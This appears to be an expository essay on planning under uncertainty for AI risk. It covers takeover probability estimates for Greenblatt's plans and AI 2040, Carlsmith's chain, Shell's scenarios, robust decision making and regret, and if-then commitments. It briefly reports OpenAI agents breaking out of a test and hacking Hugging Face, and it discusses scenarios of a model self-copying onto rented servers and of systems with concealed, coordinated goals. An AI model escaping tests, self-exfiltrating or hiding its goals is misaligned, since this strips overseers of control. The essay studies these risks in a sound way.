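The probabilities in AI strategy are personal estimates, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they escape control. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives such estimates for five situations, ordered by how much political will exists to prevent a disaster. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which has five plans of its own. The letters used for the plans in the two works overlap but don't match.

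| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong international cooperation | About ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months of lead, spent on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handover of work to AIs |
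| D | A small team inside a company that has little interest | A limited share of computing power, used to get research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | No dedicated safety effort, so the priority is to create more political will |

Greenblatt's estimates of AI takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, even though someone choosing freely from this list would pick Plan A. He also stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

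Expected value explains this, because no reader of the list can simply choose a plan. A researcher or campaigner can only shift the odds between plans. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the total risk by 0.68 points. If a middle plan carried a risk of 40%, a figure chosen only for illustration, shifting one point from Plan E to that plan would cut the total by 0.35 points, about half as much. If the second shift is more than twice as easy to achieve, it is the better use of effort. A company's staff can probably do more to influence how their employer spends a six-month lead than to bring about a treaty between governments.

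### The odds on AI 2040

*AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a deal between the United States and China, and its authors have publicly estimated the plan's chances, but reports of their estimate differ. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the same 3–15% as Timewell and describes it as the range of the individual authors' estimates. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it". A broader event should have a higher probability, so the two ranges may well be compatible.

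At least one estimate has since changed. On 3 August 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, Kevin Frazier interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Frazier said that since the incident the probability of Plan A had risen from 15% to 18%, and that of Plan D, in which the United States simply races, had fallen from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures, which leave 62% for the remaining plans and anything else. He also said he found it very encouraging that 1,000 employees of AI companies had petitioned for the government to be able to slow AI development.

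Plan A could still fail after it is adopted. Friedman reports Plan A's estimate that the agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a commenter writing as one of the plan's authors gave a similar figure, about 50% by the time a secret project might otherwise succeed. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, where one bullet in six chambers gives a chance of about 17%.

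### A good plan and a good campaign

These figures show both how good Plan A would be if governments adopted it and how much good someone does by pushing for it, which people often confuse.

Whether adoption would be good depends heavily on the 48%. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls the computing power that would build up under the deal "dry tinder". In a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), he argues that if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. Kokotajlo accepts that more computing power would speed up AI research. He told Lawfare that ten times as much might make research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much might make it ten times as fast.

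The plan addresses this by making the new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments would hold kill switches for them, or each would build in places the other could easily seize, with Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. This is meant to return both sides to the computing power they had before the deal if it breaks down, without missile strikes. Friedman thinks this could make a crisis worse, because a government that expects to lose its data centres has a reason to act first, and a false alarm could set off the destruction. Bayesian Investor doubts that speed is the main danger, since researchers would probably have learned more about alignment by the time the deal failed.

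Whether adopting the deal lowers the total risk depends heavily on the risk without it. Suppose the deal has a 48% chance of collapse. If the risk is 50% without a deal and 10% if the deal holds, adoption lowers the total risk unless a collapse would bring a risk above 93%. If the risk is 10% without a deal and 5% if the deal holds, adoption raises the total risk once the risk after a collapse passes about 15%. Kokotajlo and Davidson could therefore agree about the danger of a collapse and still disagree about the deal. Kokotajlo is close to the first case, since he thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. Davidson's warning is strongest in the second case, and his own illustration starts from a 10% risk of extinction.

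The value of a campaign depends on how much it changes the plan's chance of adoption. If it raises that chance by one percentage point, and adoption cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, it lowers the total risk by 0.35 percentage points. That may be a large reduction for one campaign, even though the plan will probably never be adopted. Campaigning for a plan with a 60% chance of adoption could be less valuable if the campaign wouldn't change that chance.

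Sarma and colleagues argue that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the figure. They recommend forecasts conditional on what people do. Friedman gives a reason to think persuasion would change this figure very little. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If he is right, convincing more officials that AI is dangerous won't produce a deal, because the two governments would still disagree about who should come out ahead.

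A campaign can also have effects when it fails. Mowshowitz describes a view on which Plan A has poor prospects but might build support for a complete shutdown. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique a draft of the plan, worries instead that *AI 2040* reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right. He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, and Rodriguez and Cox list smaller measures he supports, such as tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. Friedman would start with crisis hotlines and limited inspections. Measures like these can do some good on branches where the two governments never sign a large treaty, and comparing only the finished plan omits that value.

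### Multiplying along a branch

The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a branch has ten steps and each has a 0.9 chance of following from the ones before, the chance that the whole branch comes true is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35. A branch can therefore be unlikely even when every step in it is convincing.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He divided the path into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

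1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
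6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In the figures for *AI 2040*, the chance of adoption is 15% and the chance that the deal then stays intact for ten years is 52%, so the chance of both is about 8%. Multiplying again by 0.85, for the chance of avoiding catastrophe, could count some cases twice. The 0.85 comes from Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe given Plan A, which may already include the cases where the deal collapses.

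Critics argue that the method tends to push estimates down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People often judge a late step as they would today, when they should assume that all the earlier steps have already happened. For example, if AIs have already done enormous damage by seeking power, many safeguards must have failed, so the next safeguard is probably weaker than it looks now. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. If an author splits one step into three and gives each a cautious-looking 80%, the total falls by almost half with no new evidence.

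A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's third step requires aligned systems to be much harder to build than misaligned ones, but a careless company might deploy a misaligned system even if an aligned one were only slightly harder to build. If an outcome has three independent routes, each with a 35% chance, any given route will probably not occur, but the chance that at least one does is about 73% (1 − 0.65³). To find the probability of an outcome, an analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the branches that end there, without counting any overlap twice.

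In a related defense of *AI 2040*, Mowshowitz points out that surprising events happen all the time, so every route to a good future will include some things that looked unlikely beforehand. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the plan because one of its steps is improbable. It is a weaker defense of the plan as a whole, because there may be many ways for AI to turn out well, but Plan A needs two particular governments to sign a deal and keep to it for about a decade. Mowshowitz adds that a good plan shouldn't rely on too many specific pieces of luck, and he thinks this one has some, but not unlimited, room to recover from failures.

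### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Many people distrust all of these figures because nobody measured them, and the record of AI forecasts is a good reason for that distrust. In a survey of AI researchers described by Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, to 2047. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Too few forecasts have also come due for anyone to check how reliable the field's forecasters are.

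An analyst can argue that a planner who refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Given the payoffs in the running example, a developer that chooses a staged release over an immediate one is acting as if the chance of a missed fault were above 5.25%. Writing the number down lets others dispute it and see when the forecaster has changed their mind. Kokotajlo publishes his estimates, and he told Lawfare that his median date for a key AI milestone moved from 2027 to 2028, then to 2030, and back to about 2028.

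Often the analyst only needs to know whether a probability is above or below the threshold at which the better choice changes. A developer that is sure the chance of a missed fault is between 10% and 30% should choose a staged release, and would gain nothing from a more exact figure. The choice is harder when the range includes the threshold. Suppose one engineer puts the chance at 2% and another at 10%. Releasing now is better at 2%, where it is worth 78 against 65 for a staged release, but worse at 10%, where it is worth 38 against 57.

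The standard advice is to average the two estimates. If the developer trusts both engineers equally, it should use 6% and choose a staged release. If it trusts the more optimistic engineer three times as much, it should use 4% and release now. The choice of plan therefore depends on how much the developer trusts each engineer, and it may have no record of their past forecasts to help it decide.

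## Looking for a plan that holds up in many futures

The developer whose two engineers disagree can also compare how much it would lose under each plan by believing the wrong engineer. If it picks a staged release and the chance of a missed fault is really 2%, it gives up 13 points of expected value. If it releases now and the chance is really 10%, it gives up 19. A staged release therefore risks the smaller loss, and the developer can see this without deciding which engineer is right.

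Robust planning applies this idea to deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the possible futures are or what their actions would lead to. Robert Lempert, a policy researcher at the RAND research organisation, helped develop the approach. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change, and that analysts should work on better decisions instead of better forecasts.

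Britain's preparations for a pandemic show how planning for a favoured forecast can fail. The government was right to expect a pandemic, but its plans depended on the details of influenza, which topped its register of risks from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says the plans made the response to COVID-19 ineffective because they did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease.

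### Scenario planning at Shell

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell developed the best-known form of scenario planning in the early 1970s, under Pierre Wack and Edward Newland. Wack, a former magazine editor, concentrated on telling plausible stories about how Shell's business environment might develop. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), the work was never really about predicting the future.

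Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts fail when a company needs them most. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they do well in ordinary years but miss the turning points. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was 2.1% growth for the American economy in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

Shell's first scenarios weren't much use either. In France, the planners created four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's policy on the oil market. A later set for the whole company varied factors such as economic growth and the taxes charged by oil-producing countries. The set covered a wide range of futures and each scenario was consistent, but senior managers could not base any decision on it. Wack concluded that combining obvious uncertainties produces only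 obvious strategies that conflict with one another.

The planners then studied how much oil each major exporter had and how much income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but if it pumped as much as the oil companies expected, it would earn more than it could spend. Indonesia needed the money but had too little oil. No exporter had both enough oil to keep up with demand and enough use for the income to want to. The planners came to see a disruption as almost inevitable, with only its timing and size in doubt.

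In September 1972, Shell's planners showed the company's top managers six scenarios. In three, an oil shortage arrived around 1975, and either private companies dealt with it, governments intervened, or nobody solved it. In the other three there was enough oil, and the planners spelled out what that would take. One of these needed three "miracles" at once: large discoveries in every oil region, producers who were happy to use up their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Managers who expected business as usual could now see what assumptions they were relying on, before the real disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

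By then the planners had added two "phantom" scenarios that they did not believe, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Those were typical times for bringing a new oil facility into service and for paying it off. Shell used the phantoms to measure how much it would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive.

Wack's team was therefore less neutral about the future than people often assume scenario planners are. By 1973 it treated a disruption as certain, which was a good forecast. The planning was robust because the team prepared for a shock of unknown date and size and checked the consequences of being wrong. Getting people to act was harder, and Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios.

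### Leaving the planner's choices out of the world

Governments now write similar scenarios about AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five worlds that British officials might face by the end of the decade. It builds them from six critical uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- who develops the best models and who can use them
- how secure and controllable AI systems are
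- how widely people adopt them
- how much human work they displace
- how far countries cooperate

The method comes from an earlier set of scenarios, written in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 report separates out job displacement as a sixth uncertainty and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. It gives no probabilities for its five scenarios and says that the real future will probably mix elements of several.

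The developer in the running example could test its staged release against these worlds. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks, so a cautious release may sacrifice sales for little gain in safety. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Withdrawing one closed model would do little to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. In "Take-Off", leading systems have concealed goals and can coordinate, so a quiet first stage is weak evidence that a model is safe. The developer would learn that its plan relies on withdrawal working and on the fault appearing early, and could look for ways to rely less on both.

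The British scenarios leave out any policy response by the British government, so officials can use them to test policies. If a scenario already included a law that forced companies to report AI accidents, an official who tried adding such a law would find that it made no difference. Similarly, in the running example, the columns have to stay the same when the developer moves from one row to another. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the plan or the world caused a difference in payoff.

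*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending of the "Plateau" scenario, a leading company's last big training run disappoints investors, but people benefit from cheap and useful AI. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a group of researchers removes its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows. The European Union (EU) turns its cybersecurity agency into a cyber police force, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of very large models.

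A software company can reasonably treat that ban as outside its control. For an EU official, however, the ban is a decision, and in the story it has already been made. The ending can give the official a reason not to wait, but it can't show whether an earlier ban would have been better than no ban.

The same problem arises in how the Centre for Future Generations built the set. It narrowed 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 possible combinations, then used its own judgement to discard some and group the rest. One question is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the EU, sign a binding agreement that restricts AI development. An official deciding whether to seek such an agreement must move it from the description of the world to the list of options. *AI 2027* is a more extreme case because its endings depend on how the committee in charge votes.

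Every planner has some influence over the futures it plans for. Britain has little influence over the rivalry between the United States and China, so it can treat that rivalry as given. The American government can't, because any world with low international cooperation would reflect years of its own decisions. A scenario written for one planner may therefore be unsuitable for a more powerful one.

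Stress tests like these usually take place in workshops, where people discuss how a policy might perform. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) used fixed rules instead. He collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and wrote 15 situations in which AI assisted a person, carried out a delegated task, or acted largely on its own. One series began with AI helping a student follow a lecture and ended with it representing the student in an appeal. To pass, a university's documents had to provide everything needed to reach a decision, including someone with the authority to make it, criteria and a procedure, and strength in one area could not make up for a gap in another.

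Of the 75 combinations of university and situation, 20 passed. In six of these the documents settled the matter, and in 14 they gave a named person structured discretion to settle it. The other 55 had no adequate answer. The pass rate was 16 out of 25 when AI assisted a person, four out of 25 when it carried out a delegated task, and zero when it acted on its own. Poudyal did all the scoring himself and used a strict standard, so the steep fall in the pass rate is more informative than the total of 55. In 50 cases the documents named somebody as responsible, but only in general terms, without saying what to do in that situation.

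### Robust Decision Making

Written scenarios are easy to discuss, but a few of them cover only a small part of the possible futures, and somebody has to choose them before knowing which futures would cause trouble for the plan. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed using computers to examine a vast number of futures instead, with sustainable development as the example. The goal was to identify which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than to predict what the long-term future will bring.

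Robust Decision Making begins with a list of options, a list of uncertainties, a measure of success, and a model that calculates how each option would turn out for given values of the uncertain factors. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the next steps. Analysts run the model many times and build a database of cases, each showing how a policy performed in one plausible future. They search it for groups of cases where the policy does badly, then use these to improve the policy or to judge whether an alternative is worth its disadvantages. They repeat the process until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy.

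This resembles the random simulation described earlier, where if 15% of runs end badly, the analyst has estimated a 15% chance of a bad result. In Robust Decision Making, however, analysts spread the cases over the whole plausible range, regardless of how likely each one is. Cases that end badly therefore show that the plan has a weakness, but their share of the total doesn't measure how likely that weakness is to matter.

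Suppose the developer varies how long the fault stays dormant, how fast access widens, and how long its staff take to trace harm back to the model. It tests a staged release in 10,000 combinations of these values and gets an unacceptable result in 1,500 of them. A manager can't do much with a list of 1,500 failures. The Patient Rule Induction Method is an algorithm that looks for a simple description that covers most of them.

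The method starts with a box that contains all the cases, then repeatedly cuts a thin slice from one end of one factor's range, each time choosing the slice that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. The final box might contain the cases in which the fault stays dormant for more than 30 days and access doubles at least every two weeks. If 1,200 of its 1,400 cases are failures, then 86% of its cases are failures and it contains 80% of all failures. Further cuts would usually raise the first percentage and lower the second, so the analyst has to decide where to stop.

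These figures are invented, but they show how the method reverses the usual order of scenario planning. Wack's team wrote its scenarios first, then asked managers to test their plans against them. Here the analyst starts with a plan and ends with a scenario in which the plan fails, a slow-acting fault combined with a fast rollout. The developer can then widen access more slowly and run the cases again to see whether this creates a new weakness. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to climate policy and to water planning, where river flows and rainfall appear to be departing from recent experience.

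### Calculating regret

Analysts need a measure of how badly a plan does in each case. Payoffs alone can mislead, because in some futures every option does badly and no choice could have helped much. Regret corrects for this by comparing each option with the best one available in the same state of the world:

Regret(a, s) = best payoff in state s − payoff of option a in state s

In the running example, the best payoffs are 100 for a false alarm, 50 for a caught fault and 30 for a missed one. Subtracting each payoff from the best in its column gives the following table:

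| Option | False alarm | Real fault that monitoring catches | Real fault that monitoring misses | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 30 | 430 | 430 |
| Staged release | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Hold and retrain | 70 | 20 | 0 | 70 |

A common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, without using probabilities for the states. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, 60, although it is the best option in only one of the three states.

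Expected value favoured releasing now over a staged release, by 63 to 62. The two methods disagree because expected value averages across the states, while minimax regret uses only each option's largest regret. If the developer weights each regret by the probability of its state, the average regret is 26 for releasing now, 27 for a staged release and 59 for holding. Each figure is 89, the expected value with perfect information, minus the option's expected value, so average regret always ranks the options in the same order as expected value.

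Regret is also less pessimistic than a rule based only on the worst payoff. The worst payoffs are −400, −30 and 30, so a developer following that rule would hold the model back, even though it would probably give up 70 points. The three rules therefore lead to three different choices. "Robust" can also mean meeting a minimum standard in every state. Staged release and holding are both acceptable if the developer can accept a loss of up to 50, but only holding is acceptable if it can't accept any loss.

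### Plans that change with events

Many robust plans work because the planner can change them. In an adaptive plan, the planner chooses signposts, which are observable events that would justify a change, and sets a trigger for each, which is the exact level at which the signpost counts as reached. The planner also prepares a response, so that nobody has to invent one during a crisis.

Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues developed a version of this called dynamic adaptive policy pathways in 2013. Suppose a town protects itself by raising its dikes. This works until the sea rises past a certain level, when the town must build a storm barrier or move some houses. The planner works out the sea level at which each measure stops being enough and which other measures are still possible then. The results are drawn like a railway map, with lines for the measures and stations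 where the town can switch between them. The town can follow this plan without knowing when the sea will reach a given height, as long as it watches the sea level and starts the next measure early enough to finish it in time.

The map also shows which choices rule out others. If the town builds houses on the only suitable site for a barrier, it can no longer build the barrier. Similarly, the developer can still widen access or withdraw the model after a staged release, but after a full release it can only withdraw the model from people who have already used it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw it at all.

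In the running example, staged release is already a simple adaptive plan, with an alert as the signpost and withdrawal as the response. The developer could also plan to pause at the current stage if the number of unexplained incidents passes a fixed level, or to return to testing if another company finds the same fault in a similar model. Each addition covers another branch, but it also needs somebody to watch for the signpost and somebody with the authority to act.

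### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment names a dangerous capability and the measures a company must take if a model acquires it. The company doesn't need to predict when this will happen. Mengesha and colleagues describe capability tests under this approach as tripwires rather than forecasts. Several AI developers have published safety policies that work this way, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework.

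A commitment helps only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult. Anthropic had pledged to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards for the systems it was building. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mengesha and colleagues report that the new version makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals.

In planning terms, Anthropic added a second signpost. The pause had depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, and now it also depends on what other companies do. There is a reasonable case for this, because a plan that always pauses does badly if rivals continue. In that future, the dangerous capability may arrive at about the same time anyway, perhaps from a less careful company, and Anthropic would have less influence over what follows.

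The old rule does better if a pause would prevent an accident at Anthropic, or if rivals would follow its example. The new rule gives up some of this protection, and its second signpost is hard to observe. Thresholds differ substantially between companies, and nobody can reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. If every developer waits for proof that the others are showing restraint, none will slow down, even though each has a plan to do so.

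Anthropic can still choose to pause, but rivals and governments can't plan around a voluntary pause as they could around a commitment, because they don't know what would trigger it.

### Preparing governments for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues argue that commitments by companies also require a government that can verify whether a developer has crossed a threshold, compel it to act, and deal with the danger if it doesn't. They propose that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many possible crises, without first ranking the crises by likelihood. Defence planners call this capability-based planning.

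Officials can learn a lot from a single scenario without knowing how likely it is. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the computing company shut the machines down.

The team collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios covering every combination. They did this to avoid the bias of an earlier American exercise, in which 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. They then rated government capabilities against each scenario, judging whether a capability would be relevant, whether a government could use it without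 preparation, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help, and what harm it might do to others.

The results come from a pilot in which the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, using its own judgement instead of a large panel of experts. A full version would compare all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations before repeat ratings. Two capabilities ranked highest under most of the decision rules the team tried: getting government institutions to act, and acting jointly with other countries. A government could start on these before deciding how much risk it is willing to take.

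The result changed when the team counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright. Containing AI systems already in use met this standard in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while getting institutions to act met it in only 4%. A government that prepared only the most widely useful capabilities would therefore lack some it would need in the worst moments. In some scenarios about loss of control, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail.

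The ratings are too preliminary to guide a budget, but the advice to arrange coordination early is cheap to follow and doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but it doesn't include triggers for when the government should pay for a capability it may never need.

Another proposal from 2026 would apply Robust Decision Making to AI governance more directly, using an open-source computer model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks would test their strategies on the model, find the groups of futures in which the strategies fail, and set signposts to warn of them. A few written scenarios can't cover all the ways that conditions could combine. The consequences of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, could depend heavily on whether the island's chip factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled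 chips, and how the Dutch government controlled exports of chipmaking machines.

The proposal illustrates the idea with the board game Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else. The player would do better to test general strategies in many simulated games, learn when each one fails, and prepare for those situations. However, Othello is much easier to model than AI policy because its rules are fixed and known. According to the proposal, nobody was known to be doing this kind of modelling for AI governance yet, so there are no results to judge it by.

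### Objections to robust planning

A decision analyst would object that maximum regret ignores probability even when people know something about it. The maximum regret of releasing now is 430 whether the chance of a missed fault is one in twenty or one in a million. At one in a million, a developer following the rule would accept a regret of 30 in the much more likely case of a false alarm, to avoid a loss that almost certainly won't happen.

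Supporters can reply that they recommend the method for cases where nobody can defend such a precise figure. But they also leave out states that seem too far-fetched, which is a rough judgement of probability because it gives those states zero weight and lets any of the others decide the result. Spreading thousands of cases evenly doesn't avoid the problem, because the choice of ranges affects how often a plan fails. Mengesha and colleagues say the same about their own scenarios.

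A planner can use both methods. If the chance of a missed fault is 5%, choosing a staged release over an immediate one lowers expected value by one point and reduces the maximum regret from 430 to 60. Most developers would accept that trade. If the developer were sure that monitoring would catch any fault, the same choice would lower expected value by 21 points and offer much less protection.

The structure of the model may also be wrong. Thousands of runs can test different input values, but every run uses the same equations. Suppose the model assumes that the harm from a missed fault is proportional to the share of the public with access when the developer withdraws the product. If a full release causes a loss of 400, a loss of 30 corresponds to 7.5% of the public having access. Once access passes 10%, the loss exceeds 40, the maximum regret of a staged release exceeds 70, and holding the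 product back becomes the better choice.

The analyst can find that threshold by varying the share. But if the faulty model behaves well until nearly everyone depends on it, the early stages provide no warning. An analyst who assumed that harm would appear in proportion to access would never see this case. Written scenarios contain similar assumptions. The Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although laws or restricted access could prevent this. Analysts can build several models with different structures and prefer plans that do well in all of them, but this won't reveal futures that none of the models can generate. If many think tanks adopt the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

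Regret also has a weakness, because the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody will choose. Suppose a regulator forbids immediate release. The best available payoff if the alarm is false falls from 100 to 70, so the maximum regret of holding the model back falls from 70 to 40. The maximum regret of a staged release is still 60. Under the rule, the developer should now hold the model back instead of staging the release, even though the payoffs of both options are unchanged and the regulator removed only the option with the highest maximum regret.

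Somebody who controls the list of options can exploit this. A manager who wants a staged release can keep immediate release on the list, because its high payoff if the alarm is false makes holding look worse. Listing every feasible option and no others is a partial defence, since it only makes sense to regret missing what was actually possible. Planners can also judge each option against a fixed standard, such as a loss of no more than 50. Adding or removing an option then doesn't affect how the others score, but somebody still has to choose the standard.

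Adaptive plans can fail in a different way, because the signpost may come too late. Shell's planners were looking for the oil disruption, but it began about two years before they expected it. Suppose the developer gives the model to 1% of the public and doubles access every week. Access reaches 10%, the point at which holding would have been the better choice, in a little over three weeks. In that time, the developer's staff must notice the harm, trace it to the model and withdraw the model. If they need a month, the plan fails even though it has the right signpost and response.

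A planner can set the trigger lower, as OpenAI has done by treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A lower trigger gives the planner more time but produces more false alarms. A signpost may also come late because a company or government that has made an important advance hides it for as long as possible. If no early sign is available, the planner has to make some preparations in advance, many of which will turn out to be unnecessary.

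The developer can also gain time by moving more slowly. If it doubles access every month instead of every week, it has more than three months to find the fault. But if the warning is a false alarm, the delay reduces the payoff from the original plan's 70. If the payoff falls below 30, the slower release does worse than holding in that state and also has a higher maximum regret.

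## Judging a plan by its most favourable branch

Planners who use robust methods judge a staged release by how it performs in every state they consider. People who propose a plan for AI more often describe only the branch in which the plan works, and their readers compare that branch with whatever they fear would happen otherwise. The choice of which branches to consider can determine which option looks better before anyone discusses the plan itself.

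A developer can judge each option by its best branch, a rule decision theorists call maximax. In the running example, the best payoffs are 100 for releasing now, 70 for a staged release and 30 for holding, so a developer using this rule releases now. The rule ignores every bad outcome and all probabilities. The developer would still release now if a missed fault led to a loss of 40,000 instead of 400, or if the chance of a false alarm were 1% instead of 80%.

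The maximin rule judges each plan by its worst branch instead. It favours holding the model back, which guarantees a payoff of 30, however much the developer gives up if nothing is wrong. The developer would still hold even if releasing the model during a false alarm were worth 10,000. Whoever lists the states also has a lot of influence over the choice. Suppose someone adds a state in which a careless competitor takes over the market during the delay, so that holding loses 50 and a staged release loses only 10. The worst payoff of holding is now −50, so maximin picks a staged release.

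In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. If the best payoff gets weight w, releasing now scores 500w − 400, a staged release scores 100w − 30, and holding scores 30. A staged release wins when w is between 0.6 and 0.925. However, w measures only how optimistic the developer chooses to be, and the score still leaves out the middle column of the table.

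Few people would explicitly defend the best-branch rule. They usually follow it by accident, which can happen in several ways.

### Taking the success story for the forecast

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to predict that a task will go according to plan even when they know that similar tasks have usually overrun.

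Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted they would take 33.9 days on average. Their estimates averaged 27.4 days if everything went as well as it possibly could, and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They actually took 55.5 days on average. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date.

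The students' ordinary prediction was about a week longer than their best case and about two weeks shorter than their worst. Buehler and colleagues traced this to what people think about when they predict. Students who thought aloud mostly described how they would do the work and rarely mentioned how long earlier work had taken. Recalling past assignments did little to correct their predictions unless they also had to explain how the current assignment could take as long as usual. People who predicted someone else's finishing time were more pessimistic.

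Writing a pessimistic story beside an optimistic one may do little to correct a forecast. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked some participants to describe how a task might go badly, and others to describe both a good and a bad version, before predicting when they would finish. The pessimistic stories had little effect on the predictions.

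These were small personal tasks, and someone reading another person's AI scenario is more like the outside observers, who were less optimistic. The people most at risk of judging a plan by its most favourable branch are those who wrote it. Adding a pessimistic branch may not be enough to prevent this, because they can write it and still expect the favourable one.

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a version of the fallacy in how the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*. A writer who always picks the most plausible next step produces a story in which nothing unexpected happens. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views, Harms lists events that could interrupt that story, such as tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal. Such events can slow AI down more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it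 up. He therefore thinks people lose control around the end of 2027 in the most likely single story, but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one.

A plan's most likely sequence of events can be better than its average outcome. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time and a 20% chance of finishing six months late. A writer who picks the most likely result at every stage will describe a project with no delays. That is the most likely single sequence, but it has only an 11% chance of happening, and the average delay is a year.

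The best-known remedy comes from research on construction. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects, worth about $90 billion, in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

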